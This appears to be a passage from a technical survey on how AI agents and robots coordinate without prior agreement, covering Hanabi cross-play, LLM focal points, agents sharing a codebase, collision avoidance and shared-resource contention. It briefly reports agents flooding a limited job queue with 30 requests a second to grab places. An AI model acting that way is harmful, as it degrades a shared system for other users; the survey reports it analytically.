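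Researchers measure how much agents lose with unfamiliar partners through cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs and compares their score with their self-play score, the one they get with the partners they trained with. The standard test is the card game Hanabi. Players work together to build five stacks of cards, one per colour, each in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Each player sees the other players' cards but not their own. A player can use one of a limited supply of tokens to give a hint, which points out every card of one colour or one rank in a partner's hand. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) describes a private convention in which the hint "blue" means that the partner should play the leftmost card. A pair that has trained together can score very well with such codes, but a new partner will take the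 hint to be about blue cards.

### Removing arbitrary conventions from training

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) proposed training each agent as though its partner might have relabelled the game in any way that leaves the game itself unchanged. In the three-action game, swapping the labels 1 and 2 leaves the payoffs the same, so other-play applies that swap to each agent at random during training. Two agents that both intend to play 1 then match only half the time, and their average payoff falls from 2 to (2 − 2)/2 = 0. The swap doesn't affect action 3, which still pays 1, so the agents learn to play 3.

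The colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, and *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) describes a training method that uses this fact. At the start of each game, the program randomly rearranges the colours for one of the two players, who sees and acts through that rearrangement until the game ends. One player's blue may be the other's red, so a code that depends on blue stops working. Ranks are not interchangeable, because every stack runs from 1 to 5. Agents trained this way tend to hint the rank of a playable card, and the partner often plays it safely without knowing its colour.

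Other-play has two weaknesses. It requires knowing the game's symmetries in advance, and even when they are all known, there may be several best policies that are incompatible with one another.

Forkel and colleagues do not need a list. Many learning algorithms already add a small bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions, so that agents keep exploring. Forkel and colleagues prove that with a large enough bonus, every starting point leads to the same joint policy, which treats interchangeable actions alike. In the three-action game, the bonus's weight must exceed a threshold between 1.0 and 1.2. The resulting policy can be close to random and score badly, so after training they make each agent always take its most probable action.

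The proof covers an idealised learner that stores a separate probability for every situation, but the method also works with neural networks in Hanabi. In that game, a standard algorithm with an entropy weight of 0.05 scored almost as well in cross-play as in self-play and beat all the earlier specialised methods. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best methods now score 24 or more out of 25 in cross-play, experienced human players 20 or more, and the strongest LLM agents about 15 on average. The LLM average overstates their ability, because those agents had extra software to make deductions for them and kept their points when a game ended in failure, which normally scores zero.

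The agents paired in Hanabi had far more in common than two companies' products would, because they came from runs of one algorithm that differed only in their random numbers. The method can lead agents to agree on a bad policy. In the card game Yokai, a bonus strong enough to make every run agree left the agents playing extremely poorly.

### Training with varied partners or in varied environments

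Another remedy is to let an agent practise with many partners. Researchers usually test this in Overcooked, a simulated kitchen where two cooks prepare and serve soup for a shared reward. *ZSC-Eval* (2023) describes how different kitchen layouts place different demands on the cooks. In Forced Coordination, for example, they stand in separate parts of the kitchen and must work together to make the soup.

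A popular method of this sort, fictitious co-play, starts by training a population of agents in self-play and saving copies at different stages, from clumsy to expert. It then trains one new agent to do as well as possible with all of them, which exposes it to several conventions and teaches it to adapt to its partner. But each new task needs its own population, and Jha and colleagues suspected that the agent's skill would not transfer beyond the layout in which it had practised.

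They tested this with a grid game in which two agents earn 3 points per step while standing on different green squares and lose 1 point every step. In the basic version, the squares never move. Self-play agents learned fixed habits, such as "red goes up, blue goes down", and failed with partners from other training runs. Fictitious co-play did better on that layout but failed when the squares or starting positions moved slightly.

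Jha and colleagues' own method, cross-environment cooperation, uses self-play with a single partner but changes the layout in every episode. Its agents scored 0.931 with new partners on a layout they had never seen. An ideal agent that always adapts to its partner would score 0.955, because it would lose 3 points on the way to its square and gain 2 in each of the other 97 steps, for 191 of a possible 200 points. A habit tied to one square is useless once the squares move, so varied layouts probably discourage arbitrary conventions much as other-play's relabelling does.

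The method also worked in Overcooked, where Jha and colleagues wrote a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens and trained every method for the same 3 billion steps. When people played with the agents, the cross-environment agents outscored those trained with a population of partners, and people rated them better to cooperate with than the agents from any other method. Forkel and colleagues found that increasing the weight of the entropy bonus could keep improving cross-play scores in Overcooked up to a weight of 0.50, while the earlier work they knew of had used 0.1 at most.

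Bandyopadhyay (2025), in *Multi-Agent Autonomous Decision Making in Artificial Intelligence*, shows that an agent cannot choose a policy that works with all members of a population if it knows only that they are individually rational and coordinate reliably with one another. Drivers in a country that keeps left and drivers in a country that keeps right both fit this description, so the agent would not know which side to drive on. It can get the missing information by watching members of the population interact, and he proves an upper bound on how much observation it needs.

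### Whether language models converge without talking

LLM agents may be better at coordinating with unfamiliar partners because they have learned from much of the same human writing. People who cannot communicate often coordinate by choosing a focal point, an option that stands out to everyone. For example, many people choose 1, 50 or 100 when asked to pick the same number between 1 and 100 as someone else.

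Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each question offers a short list, such as five times of the week, and two players succeed only if they pick the same item. The score is the probability that two randomly chosen answers match, multiplied by the number of options, so random choice scores about 1 and perfect agreement on a five-item list scores 5.

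A mixed group of seven models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham ones. The failures show how different the models' focal points can be from people's. Given the prizes champagne, chocolate, money, nothing and a trophy, people trying to match overwhelmingly chose money and scored 4.33, while the models tended to choose chocolate and scored 2.71. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people guessing a partner's answer mostly chose 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number.

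Models of one family did agree more often. These are the average scores when the players were told to coordinate:

| Questions | People | Three Llama models | Two Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

Aharon and colleagues attribute the family effect to less varied output. Part of the effect may come from the measure, which pools repeated answers from every model in a group. If each model contributed equally, about half the pairs in the Qwen group matched a model with itself, compared with about one in seven in the mixed group. The result therefore supports the expectation that copies and close relatives will choose alike, but it is weaker evidence about two different models from one company.

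Longer reasoning didn't improve agreement and sometimes reduced it. GPT-oss-120B often produced an elaborate argument and then took the first item on the list, although the researchers had shuffled the lists. Agreement improved, matching or beating the human scores, when a prompt told the models that they and their partner were both from Nottingham, or both from Amsterdam, and should choose accordingly. But this prompt also gave every model the same extra clue, which agents from separate developers might not have.

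Players lose nothing by trying to match on a list. Hayler and colleagues studied a game in which a wrong assumption about the partner can lead to a large loss. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and can switch on a light for Bob, who then guesses the animal. The pair gains 10 if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. "On means cat" and "on means dog" are equally good codes, but Alice and Bob haven't agreed on either. Alice can instead give up 5 to remove the wall between them, which lets Bob see the animal and guarantees the pair a total of 5. This is the best choice for strangers, since an arbitrary code would average 0 if Bob always guessed.

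In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, but it still chose "on means cat". GPT-5.2, as Bob, called "on means dog" the natural convention. Telling a model that its partner was a copy of itself made coordination worse. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of trials without this information and in about 5% with it. In the other trials where it had this information, it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob could not tell from the light which animal it was.

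Hayler and colleagues also had five models write programs for both roles and then mixed the programs. In some runs, the prompt included the principle of avoiding any convention that an equivalent one could replace. This principle expresses the idea behind other-play in plain language, and separate developers could adopt it without knowing the task.

| Where Alice's and Bob's programs came from | Average score | With the written principle |
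|---|---|---|
| Written together by one model | 9.75 | 5.50 |
| Written separately by the same model | 2.41 | 4.55 |
| Written by different models | −0.51 | 4.46 |

When the models played directly instead of writing programs, the principle brought every pairing of four models to exactly 5. Newer models don't reliably reach the safe choice on their own. At high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 removed the wall in 74% of trials, Grok 4.5 in 49%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 11%, far less often than its predecessor GPT-5.2.

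The principle can also hurt agents that meet the same partner repeatedly, because avoiding every arbitrary convention prevents them from establishing a useful one. In a ten-round version of the game, where partners have time to establish a code, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points without the principle. With it, the model played safe in every round and scored 50.

### Talking through a maze that neither agent can fully see

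Agents that can talk can agree on a convention, but they still have to understand each other, and each may hold information that the other needs. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026), presented at the language-modelling conference COLM, tested 32 models on mazes of 6 × 6 squares. Each of two agents received a copy of the map with about half the squares hidden, and the two copies together showed the whole maze. The agents could write to each other however they liked for up to 50 turns, but both had to agree on every move.

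The score is the fraction of the route that the agents covered. If the shortest path is eight steps long and they stop two steps from the goal, they score 0.75. For comparison, each model solved mazes alone, once with the full map and once with both half-maps. The second solo test separates the difficulty of combining two maps from the difficulty of working with a partner.

Half the models solved nearly every maze alone with the full map, and about a third did noticeably worse with two half-maps. Almost all the models did even worse when they had to work with a copy of themselves, and the drop was especially large for small models trained to imitate larger ones. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current models, but the comparison shows that a model that does a task well alone may not do it well with a partner.

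Some failures came from unstated conventions. In one exchange between two copies of Grok 3, one agent wrote positions as row then column, and the other read them as column then row. The start (1, 1) and the goal (5, 5) are the same in either order, so neither agent had an early sign of the mistake.

The agent that spoke first had a large influence on the pair's score. Two copies of OpenAI's o3 scored 0.88, and two copies of the weaker GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.39. A mixed pair scored 0.77 when o3 began and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini began. In Davidson and colleagues' example, o3 opened by listing every square it could see, with a clear coordinate system, and asking for the missing ones. GPT-4.1-mini tended to open by suggesting a move to the right. When o3 had to reply to such an opening, it partly copied the style and planned one step at a time.

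A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the result, even when another copy of GPT-4.1-mini then replaced it. At that point o3 had seen only half the map and couldn't have revealed the solution, so the benefit must have come from how the message set up the conversation. Bringing in o3 after two weak models had been talking for a while helped less. Anyone combining a costly model with a cheap one would therefore do better to have the costly model start the conversation than to bring it in later.

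### Sharing a codebase

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a larger test, in which groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. The agents in each group ran on the same Claude model. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and they shared a forum and a code repository.

Anthropic tracked the fraction of pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) that the group merged. It also tracked code sharing, which is the proportion of each file that other agents had written, averaged over the files an agent worked on, with more weight on files where that agent had written more. An agent that works only on its own files scores zero.

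| Model | Changes merged | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Few, and fewer as groups grew | Agents worked on the same files, but their changes often conflicted |
| Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | Most | Very little; agents kept to their own files |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | Relatively high |

With 80 agents, the Sonnet 4.6 group opened 876 pull requests and the Opus 4.6 group opened 980, but they closed few of them. Assigning roles in advance or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. Agents can reach a high merge rate either by combining their work well or by avoiding each other, and only the code-sharing figure distinguishes the two. Neither figure measures quality, and every group's game was bad, with an incomprehensible interface and a pace unsuited to human players.

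Coordination was easier when the agents didn't depend on one another's work. In another Anthropic test, 45 agents with a shared forum looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, and some built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. The Mythos Preview group found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. But the group processed about four times as much text and could search anywhere, whereas the separate agents were limited to specified parts of the code. Within those parts, the two approaches were about equally efficient.

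Agents that run on the same model also tend to have the same idea at the same time. In an early version of the game project, 18 of 30 agents gave their code branch the same name. This helps when agents need to make matching choices, but it hurts when they need to spread out, as when identical agents crowd the same resource.

### When to believe another agent

An agent that relies on others for information can err by trusting an unreliable source or by ignoring a lone dissenter who is right. Anthropic tested for each error.

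In the test for misplaced trust, one agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it couldn't observe. Four scripted scouts reported on overlapping parts of that world, and one of them lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but because the reports overlapped, a false one would eventually contradict an honest one. At higher rates of lying, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

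The test for ignored dissent used a hidden profile design. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the wrong option, and each fact that favoured the right one was known to only one agent. The agents talked and then voted. Over 400 trials per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17 to 36% for groups of the other models and 50% for random guessing. A single agent that held all the facts was right almost every time, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the low scores.

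A group can fail this test because the agent with the decisive fact never mentions it, or drops it once the others agree with one another. It can also fail because the agent speaks up but doesn't persuade the others. The percentages don't separate these cases, so only some of the failures may come from a lack of trust.

Suppose the decisive fact does come out, and three agents favour option A while a fourth reports something that points to B. Let t be the probability that the group accepts such a lone report, whoever makes it. If the lone agent is right, the group chooses correctly with probability t. If the lone agent is lying, the group chooses correctly with probability 1 − t. When the two situations are equally common, the group's overall chance of being right is

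½t + ½(1 − t) = ½,

whatever the value of t. Raising t only exchanges one error for the other. If honest dissenters are more common than liars, the best single setting is to accept every lone report, which means falling for every lie. A group does better only if its trust depends on evidence about the report or its source. If it could tell honest dissenters from liars 80% of the time, it would be right 80% of the time.

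Mythos 5 did best on both tests, which is hard to explain by a general tendency to trust more or less than the other models. A lying scout eventually contradicts what two other scouts have reported, while the fact that decides a hidden profile contradicts only the others' conclusion. An agent could therefore check whether a surprising report conflicts with known facts or only with the majority's opinion. That check fails if a liar invents something nobody else can verify, and the agent then needs to know the source's record or motives. Anthropic notes that courts discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness, and that the risk to their reputation discourages people from lying, though agents that meet for the first time usually have no reputation to lose.

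## Avoiding collisions in space and in shared resources

Two robots that meet in a warehouse aisle may have only a second or two before they collide, which leaves little time to compare reports. Many robots cannot exchange messages at all. Each robot sees roughly where the other is and how fast it is moving, and must choose a velocity that will still be safe after the other has chosen its own.

### Velocity obstacles and the shared swerve

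Robotics researchers often simplify each robot to a disc. Whether discs A and B collide depends on their relative velocity, which is A's velocity minus B's. The velocity obstacle is the set of relative velocities that would bring the two discs into contact within a chosen time. Dergachev and Yakovlev (2025), in *Decentralized Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance With Model Predictive Path Integral*, define it in this way:

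VO = { v : t·v lies in D(p_B − p_A, r_A + r_B) for some t from 0 to τ }

Here p_A and p_B are the positions of the centres, r_A and r_B are the radii, D(p, r) is a disc with centre p and radius r, and τ is how many seconds ahead the agents look. A can be treated as a point if B is enlarged to the combined radius, r_A + r_B. A relative velocity is in the set if it carries the point into the enlarged disc within τ seconds. On a diagram of velocities, the set is a cone with a rounded tip.

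Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), which Jur van den Berg and colleagues published in 2011, turns this set into a rule for each agent:

1. A checks whether the current relative velocity lies in the velocity obstacle.
2. If so, A finds u, the smallest change that moves the relative velocity to the edge of the set.
3. A takes responsibility for half of u. It rules out every velocity v that fails the condition (v − (v_A + ½u)) · n ≥ 0, where v_A is its current velocity and n is the direction that points straight out of the set.
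4. A repeats this for each neighbour, then picks the remaining velocity closest to the one it would prefer.
5. A moves for a fraction of a second and starts again.

B follows the same steps and makes the other half of the change in the opposite direction, so together they change the relative velocity by u. Earlier methods had each agent make the full change, and Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, note that this tends to produce oscillation. After both agents have swerved fully, their old courses look safe again, so they return to them.

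Suppose two disc-shaped agents, each with a radius of 0.5 m, approach head-on at 1 m/s each with their centres 4 m apart. Their relative velocity is 2 m/s, so they will touch in 1.5 seconds. Their combined radius is 1 m, so the angle between each side of the cone and the line joining the centres has a sine of 1/4. The smallest change in relative velocity that takes them out of the cone is therefore 2 × 1/4 = 0.5 m/s (for any τ of at least 2 seconds), and each agent contributes 0.25 m/s, nearly all of it sideways. The table shows how close the centres would come if the agents adjusted once and then kept their new velocities.

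| Who adjusts | Total change in relative velocity | Closest distance between centres | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 m | Collision |
| One agent, by 0.25 m/s | 0.25 m/s | about 0.5 m | Collision |
| Both agents, by 0.25 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 1 m | They just graze past |
| One agent, by 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 1 m | They just graze past |
| Both agents, by 0.5 m/s | 1 m/s | about 1.9 m | A needlessly wide detour |

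If only one agent makes its half of the change, the discs collide, because their centres come within 0.5 m of each other and need to stay 1 m apart. ORCA's guarantee therefore holds only if both agents follow its rule. An agent that replans ten times a second can notice that the other has not made its half of the change and correct again, but it has less room each time. It could also make the full change itself, as ORCA does for stationary obstacles. This is safe whether or not the other agent reacts to it, but if both agents do it, they take a wide detour.

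In this example, the relative velocity lies exactly in the middle of the cone, so the way out on the left is as short as the way out on the right. If A swerves to its own left and B to its own right, both move towards the same wall and remain on a collision course. They need a convention, such as "each swerves to its own right", to choose between the two equally good solutions.

### When positions are noisy

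ORCA assumes that A knows exactly where B is. If A's estimate is wrong by 20 cm, a path that should just graze B's disc will cut through it. The usual remedy is to plan as though the robot were larger than it is. Dergachev and Yakovlev choose the extra radius so that B's true position lies within that distance of the measured one with a set probability q. When the measurement error has the same standard deviation σ in every direction, their formula reduces to

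extra radius = σ √(−2 ln(1 − q)).

With σ = 0.1 m and q = 0.9975, the margin is about 0.35 m. The robots in the tests had a radius of 0.3 m, so each planned as though it were more than twice its actual width. A second margin covers errors in how a robot carries out its commands.

In one set of simulations, 2 to 15 robots started around a circle 12 m across and each had to reach the opposite side, so they all headed for the centre. In the other set, 5 to 25 robots had random starting points and goals in a square 20 m wide. A run succeeded if every robot reached its goal within 1,000 steps without a collision.

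| Method | Circle: success | Circle: collision | Random: success | Random: collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA adapted to wheeled robots | 74.3% | 0% | 98% | 0% |
| Buffered cells | 99.3% | 0.7% | 85.4% | 0% |
| Sampling planner with ORCA, no noise margins | 85% | 15% | 96.8% | 3.2% |
| The same planner with noise margins | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

In *Decentralized Probabilistic Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance Using Buffered Uncertainty-Aware Voronoi Cells* (2022), each robot computes a region around itself and stays inside it. The shape of the region keeps the probability of a collision below a chosen threshold. The last two methods simulate many possible command sequences and average them, giving more weight to the better ones.

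Noise margins eliminated the collisions, though the robots took slightly longer to arrive. The method in the first row also had no collisions, but more than a quarter of its circle runs failed. Dergachev and Yakovlev report that the first two methods often left robots stuck without colliding, so a collision rate is misleading without an arrival rate.

*A Predictive Cooperative Collision Avoidance for Multi-Robot Systems Using Control Barrier Function* (2025) reports that a large margin makes robots' paths oscillate, and that choosing a margin is hard when robots and obstacles differ.

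### When intentions are hidden

A wider disc doesn't help much if the other robot is about to turn, because the robot's position and velocity show its current heading but not its destination. Dergachev and Yakovlev's planner assumes that neighbours will keep their current velocity, which is wrong when a neighbour changes course. Other systems predict a range of future positions. *DOBB* (Alarcon Granadeno and Cleland-Huang, 2026) describes an earlier learned policy for driving among pedestrians that used both the predicted positions and their uncertainty. It had fewer collisions than a version that ignored the uncertainty.

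Agents can also send each other information about where they are going. In *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance*, Koirala and Campbell (2026) trained simulated robots to invent their own messages. Each robot knew its own goal, size and preferred speed, but could see only its nearest neighbour. At every step it turned this observation into a list of numbers and sent it to the others. Each robot weighted the messages it received by how relevant they seemed, combined them and generated a short sequence of moves. It carried out only the first move before planning again.

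Nobody specified what the numbers in the robots' messages should mean. The policy learned in scenes with four robots by imitating CADRL, an older method that observes every agent. During training, a separate network that was given every robot's position and goal helped shape the messages, so that a robot could use the ones it received to predict its next observation. Koirala and Campbell conclude that the messages convey intent. This is plausible because a sender's observation includes the distance and direction to its goal, which its neighbours cannot see.

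The table gives the fraction of agents that reached their goals without a collision.

| Policy | Four agents | Four agents, two of which ignore the others | Eight agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADRL, which sees every agent | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Koirala and Campbell's method | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Simpler imitation, with messages | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Simpler imitation, without messages | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
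| Koirala and Campbell's method, without messages | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.52 |

Removing the messages cut success with four agents from 0.97 to 0.31. That drop overstates how much the task depends on messages, because a simpler policy reached 0.62 without any. Messages also helped the simpler policy, raising its score to 0.79. The fall to 0.80 with two uncooperative agents resembles the problem with ORCA. The policy learned from scenes in which the other agents also give way, and it does worse when they don't.

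Koirala and Campbell then blocked all messages for part of each run. The robots had not trained with such dropouts and had no warning of them. When no messages arrived, a robot continued with the plan from its previous step, with small corrections for what it could see. In the example runs, all four robots still arrived when messages were blocked 50% or 75% of the time, but only one did at 95%. Over 50 random runs at each level, success declined gradually as more messages were blocked. A robot can do without new messages for a while because its neighbours' goals stay the same, but it must have received those goals at some point.

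### When some agents respond more slowly

ORCA also assumes that an agent can adopt its new velocity immediately. Real agents need time to brake and turn, and some need more than others. With constant braking, the stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. At 2 m/s, an agent that brakes at 3.5 m/s² stops in 0.57 m, while one that brakes at 2.5 m/s² needs 0.8 m, so the second agent needs more space even if both are the same size.

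Alarcon Granadeno and Cleland-Huang tested how learned policies perform when agents move differently than they did in training. A policy trained on simulated agents that carried out every command instantly failed in only 1.8% of test scenarios with instant motion, but in more than 80% when agents had realistic limits on acceleration and turning. A policy trained with those limits failed in 54% of scenarios with instant motion, almost always because agents ran out of time before reaching their goals.

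Their own method, DOBB, draws three nested rectangles around each agent and updates them at every step:

- The smallest covers the agent's body plus the uncertainty in its position.
- The middle one adds the space it will enter during the next step if it continues with its last command.
- The largest adds the distance it needs for an emergency stop, including its reaction time and the time its brakes take to reach full force.

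The policy takes as input how each neighbour's rectangles overlap with the agent's own largest one. During training, the agent loses 0.01 points if the overlap involves only the neighbour's stopping space, 0.04 if it reaches the space the neighbour is about to enter, and 0.12 if it reaches the space where the neighbour may already be. The agent loses 0.25 for an actual collision and gains 1 for reaching the goal.

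The study compared four policies in 500 ten-agent scenarios. All four were trained with realistic motion, unequal agents and noisy positions. A scenario counted as a failure if there was a collision or an agent ran out of time.

| What the policy used | Failures with realistic motion | Collisions with position noise of 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary observations | 10–11% | 18.3% |
| Also the uncertainty and response limits, as numbers | 4–6% | 15.0% |
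| The rectangles | 3.6–4.5% | 12% |
| The rectangles and the overlap penalties | 1.7–4.5% | below 2% |

The last column tests the policies with more position noise than in training, where the standard deviation never exceeded 0.2 m. A policy that receives the uncertainty as a number must still learn how much extra room to leave, and what it learns may not hold outside the training range. DOBB calculates the extra room directly. Averaged over realistic and instant motion, DOBB failed in 2.6% of scenarios, and 1.9% involved collisions alone.

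At high noise, DOBB replaces collisions with delays. The rectangles grow to fill much of the free space, and agents run out of time because they are allowed to go almost nowhere. That may be a good trade for two delivery robots, but it is less attractive on a road where the delay holds up an ambulance.

### Deadlock between cautious agents

Robots are in deadlock when they have stopped short of their goals and their own rules will never start them moving again. Grover and colleagues studied it in robots that use control barrier functions, which limit how fast two robots may approach each other as the gap between them closes. If the centres are a distance d apart and must stay at least D apart, each robot may approach the other at no more than

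γ(d² − D²) / 4d,

where γ is a constant that the designer chooses. With D = 1 m and γ = 1 per second, the limit is 0.94 m/s at a distance of 4 m, 0.375 m/s at 2 m and zero at 1 m. Each robot takes the permitted velocity closest to the one that leads straight to its goal.

When both robots and both goals are on one line and each robot blocks the other's path, the robots slow down as they approach and stop face to face at the minimum distance. Either could safely move sideways, but a sideways velocity is no closer to "straight ahead" than standing still, so neither moves. Grover and colleagues prove that this happens for any positive speed settings. Making one robot more aggressive doesn't help, because the safety limit still stops it.

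Symmetry causes many such deadlocks. With the method in *Rule-Based Lloyd Algorithm for Multi-Robot Motion Planning and Control* (2023), robots can deadlock before reaching their goals only if their arrangement is symmetric. Robots that have arrived can also block the rest, so the method lets other robots push them a limited distance from their goals.

A small random movement often frees two deadlocked robots, but Grover and colleagues point out that they can get stuck again. They designed a procedure that provably gets robots out of deadlock and tested it with two and three robots. *LIVEPOINT* (2025) describes a way to act before robots get stuck. When two robots are about to reach a crossing at nearly the same time, one changes speed just enough to avoid the conflict. To clear the crossing first, a robot must cover its distance to the crossing plus its length in the time the other takes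 to arrive. If both are 0.5 m long and 2 m away, one has to be 25% faster than the other.

Traffic conventions break symmetry, so agents do not have to work out who goes where or who goes first each time they meet. "Keep right" lets two cars that meet head-on pass each other, and "first to arrive goes first" settles most crossings. "Give way to the car on your right" works for two cars at a junction, but if four arrive together, each has a car on its right and all of them wait. A convention can therefore resolve every meeting of two agents and still fail for a larger group. It also works only among agents that know it, and a newcomer may have to infer it from how the others behave.

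### Driverless cars that block one another

On 6 December 2025, three driverless Waymo cars blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco. Waymo confirmed in KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds* that two of the cars had made "minor contact at low speed" during a multi-point turn. The third was coming downhill and could not get through. According to ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025), it appeared to have stopped when it sensed the other two. The cars were empty. Residents could not drive out, and a man in a yellow vest came to deal with the blockage.

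The company's statement documents the contact well, but why the cars stayed put is less clear. They may have been in deadlock in Grover and colleagues' sense, or the first two may have followed an instruction to stop after any contact and wait for help. Either way, all three cars came from one operator, so having a common developer was not enough to prevent the jam.

Two weeks later, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before proceeding. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday. So many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed replies added to the congestion in some places. Philip Koopman, an outside expert on autonomous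 vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" and did not appear to be a fault in the cars' software.

Requesting confirmation is sensible for a single car, but problems arose because thousands of similar decisions relied on the same limited source of help. Waymo had introduced the requests early on, when its fleet was smaller. It responded to the problems by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

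### Names, queues and files

Programs can also collide over things that take up no space, such as a file name or a place in a queue. Agents that run on the same model are especially prone to this. In Anthropic's game project, for example, 18 of 30 agents named their branch "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images) or a compiler that can compile itself, even though they could talk to one another.

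Anthropic also asked agents to manage jobs for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. This ratio measures the agents' wasted effort, not the number of jobs they lost, which depends on how many the system could have handled.

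The two cases differ in what the agents stood to gain. No agent benefits from a clash of names, so all of them would welcome any rule that prevents one. In a queue, however, an agent can gain by asking more often. If ten agents each send one request a second and the system picks among the requests at random, each agent gets 10% of the places. An agent that switches to 30 requests a second gets 30/39, or about 77%. Once all ten have switched, each is back to 10%, and the system has to handle 300 requests a second instead of 10.

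Randomisation is the simplest way to separate identical agents. *A Survey on Open Problems for Mobile Robots* (2011) lists it, along with unique identifiers and direct communication, as a way to stop several robots from moving to the same spot. Without any of these, two agents with the same fixed policy and the same observations always do the same thing. If they share a radio channel, they both send or both stay silent, and no message ever gets through. If each sends with probability ½ instead, exactly one sends in half of the steps on average.

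Agents can avoid name clashes by adding a long enough random number. If 30 agents each add three random digits to the same name, the chance that at least two clash is just over a third. With six digits, it is about 1 in 2,300. The digits should come from a random-number generator, because agents that all thought of "mvp-game-loop" may also think of the same number.

Randomisation suits cases where a collision does little harm. At the single-lane bridge in the first section, in one equilibrium each car goes with probability 2/13 and otherwise waits. The cars then crash in about 2.4% of meetings, and each car's average payoff is about 0.15. Under a rule that gives one car priority, that car gets 2 and the other gets 1, so even the car that waits does much better than with random choice.

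Ranking the agents, for instance by serial number or time of arrival, removes the gamble. In ORCA's terms, the lower-ranked agent makes the whole change. *Adaptive Robot Navigation with Collision Avoidance subject to 2nd-order Uncertain Dynamics* (2020) describes a leader robot that plans as though the others were stationary obstacles. A ranking needs identifiers that every agent can recognise. If the ranking is fixed and the resource is always busy, an agent at the bottom may wait indefinitely. Rotating the ranking or favouring whichever agent has waited longest avoids this.

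In a reservation system, an agent claims a resource before using it. A coding agent might lock a file, edit it and release it. The system must check that the file is free and record the claim in a single step. Otherwise, two agents can both see that the file is free and both take it. Claims also need an expiry time, in case an agent stops working before it releases the file. Reservations can recreate the standoff between two robots if one agent holds file 1 and waits for file 2 while another holds file 2 and waits for file 1. Requiring every agent to claim files in numerical order prevents this, because an agent that needs both must get file 1 before it can claim file 2.

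For the job queue, the system could give each agent one numbered place and notify it when its turn comes, which would make repeated requests pointless. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents can agree on such protocols, but says its success would depend on the agents' instructions and motivations, and on how readily the underlying model collaborates. If the system doesn't enforce the agreement, an agent that keeps asking 30 times a second will still get more places than agents that follow it.

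## Cooperating at a cost when the state is hidden

An agent that held back in Anthropic's overloaded job queue would have been cooperating, because it would have given up places so that the system worked better for everyone. Knowing more about the environment could make agents more willing to cooperate, by helping them reward and punish each other at the right moment, or less willing, by showing them when cheating would benefit them most.

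### A two-state game and the value of information

*The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues, 2023) compares these effects in a simple model. Two players share an environment that is either good or poor, and play a prisoner's dilemma in every round. Cooperating costs a player c = 1 and gives the other player a benefit of b₁ = 1.8 in the good state or b₂ = 1.3 in the poor one. The table shows one player's payoff.

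| State | Both cooperate | It defects, partner cooperates | It cooperates, partner defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.8 | 1.8 | −1 | 0 |
| Poor | 0.3 | 1.3 | −1 | 0 |

The players' actions also determine the next state. Each player bases its action on what both players did in the last round and, if it is informed, on the current state. An uninformed policy specifies one of two actions for each of the four possible last rounds, so there are 2⁴ = 16 such policies. An informed policy specifies an action for each last round in each of the two states, so there are 2⁸ = 256.

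Kleshnina and colleagues modelled populations of 100 players who mostly copy players with higher payoffs but occasionally try a random policy. Players carry out the wrong action 1% of the time. The value of information is the long-run cooperation rate when everyone knows the state minus the rate when nobody does, so it is negative when players cooperate more without knowing the state.

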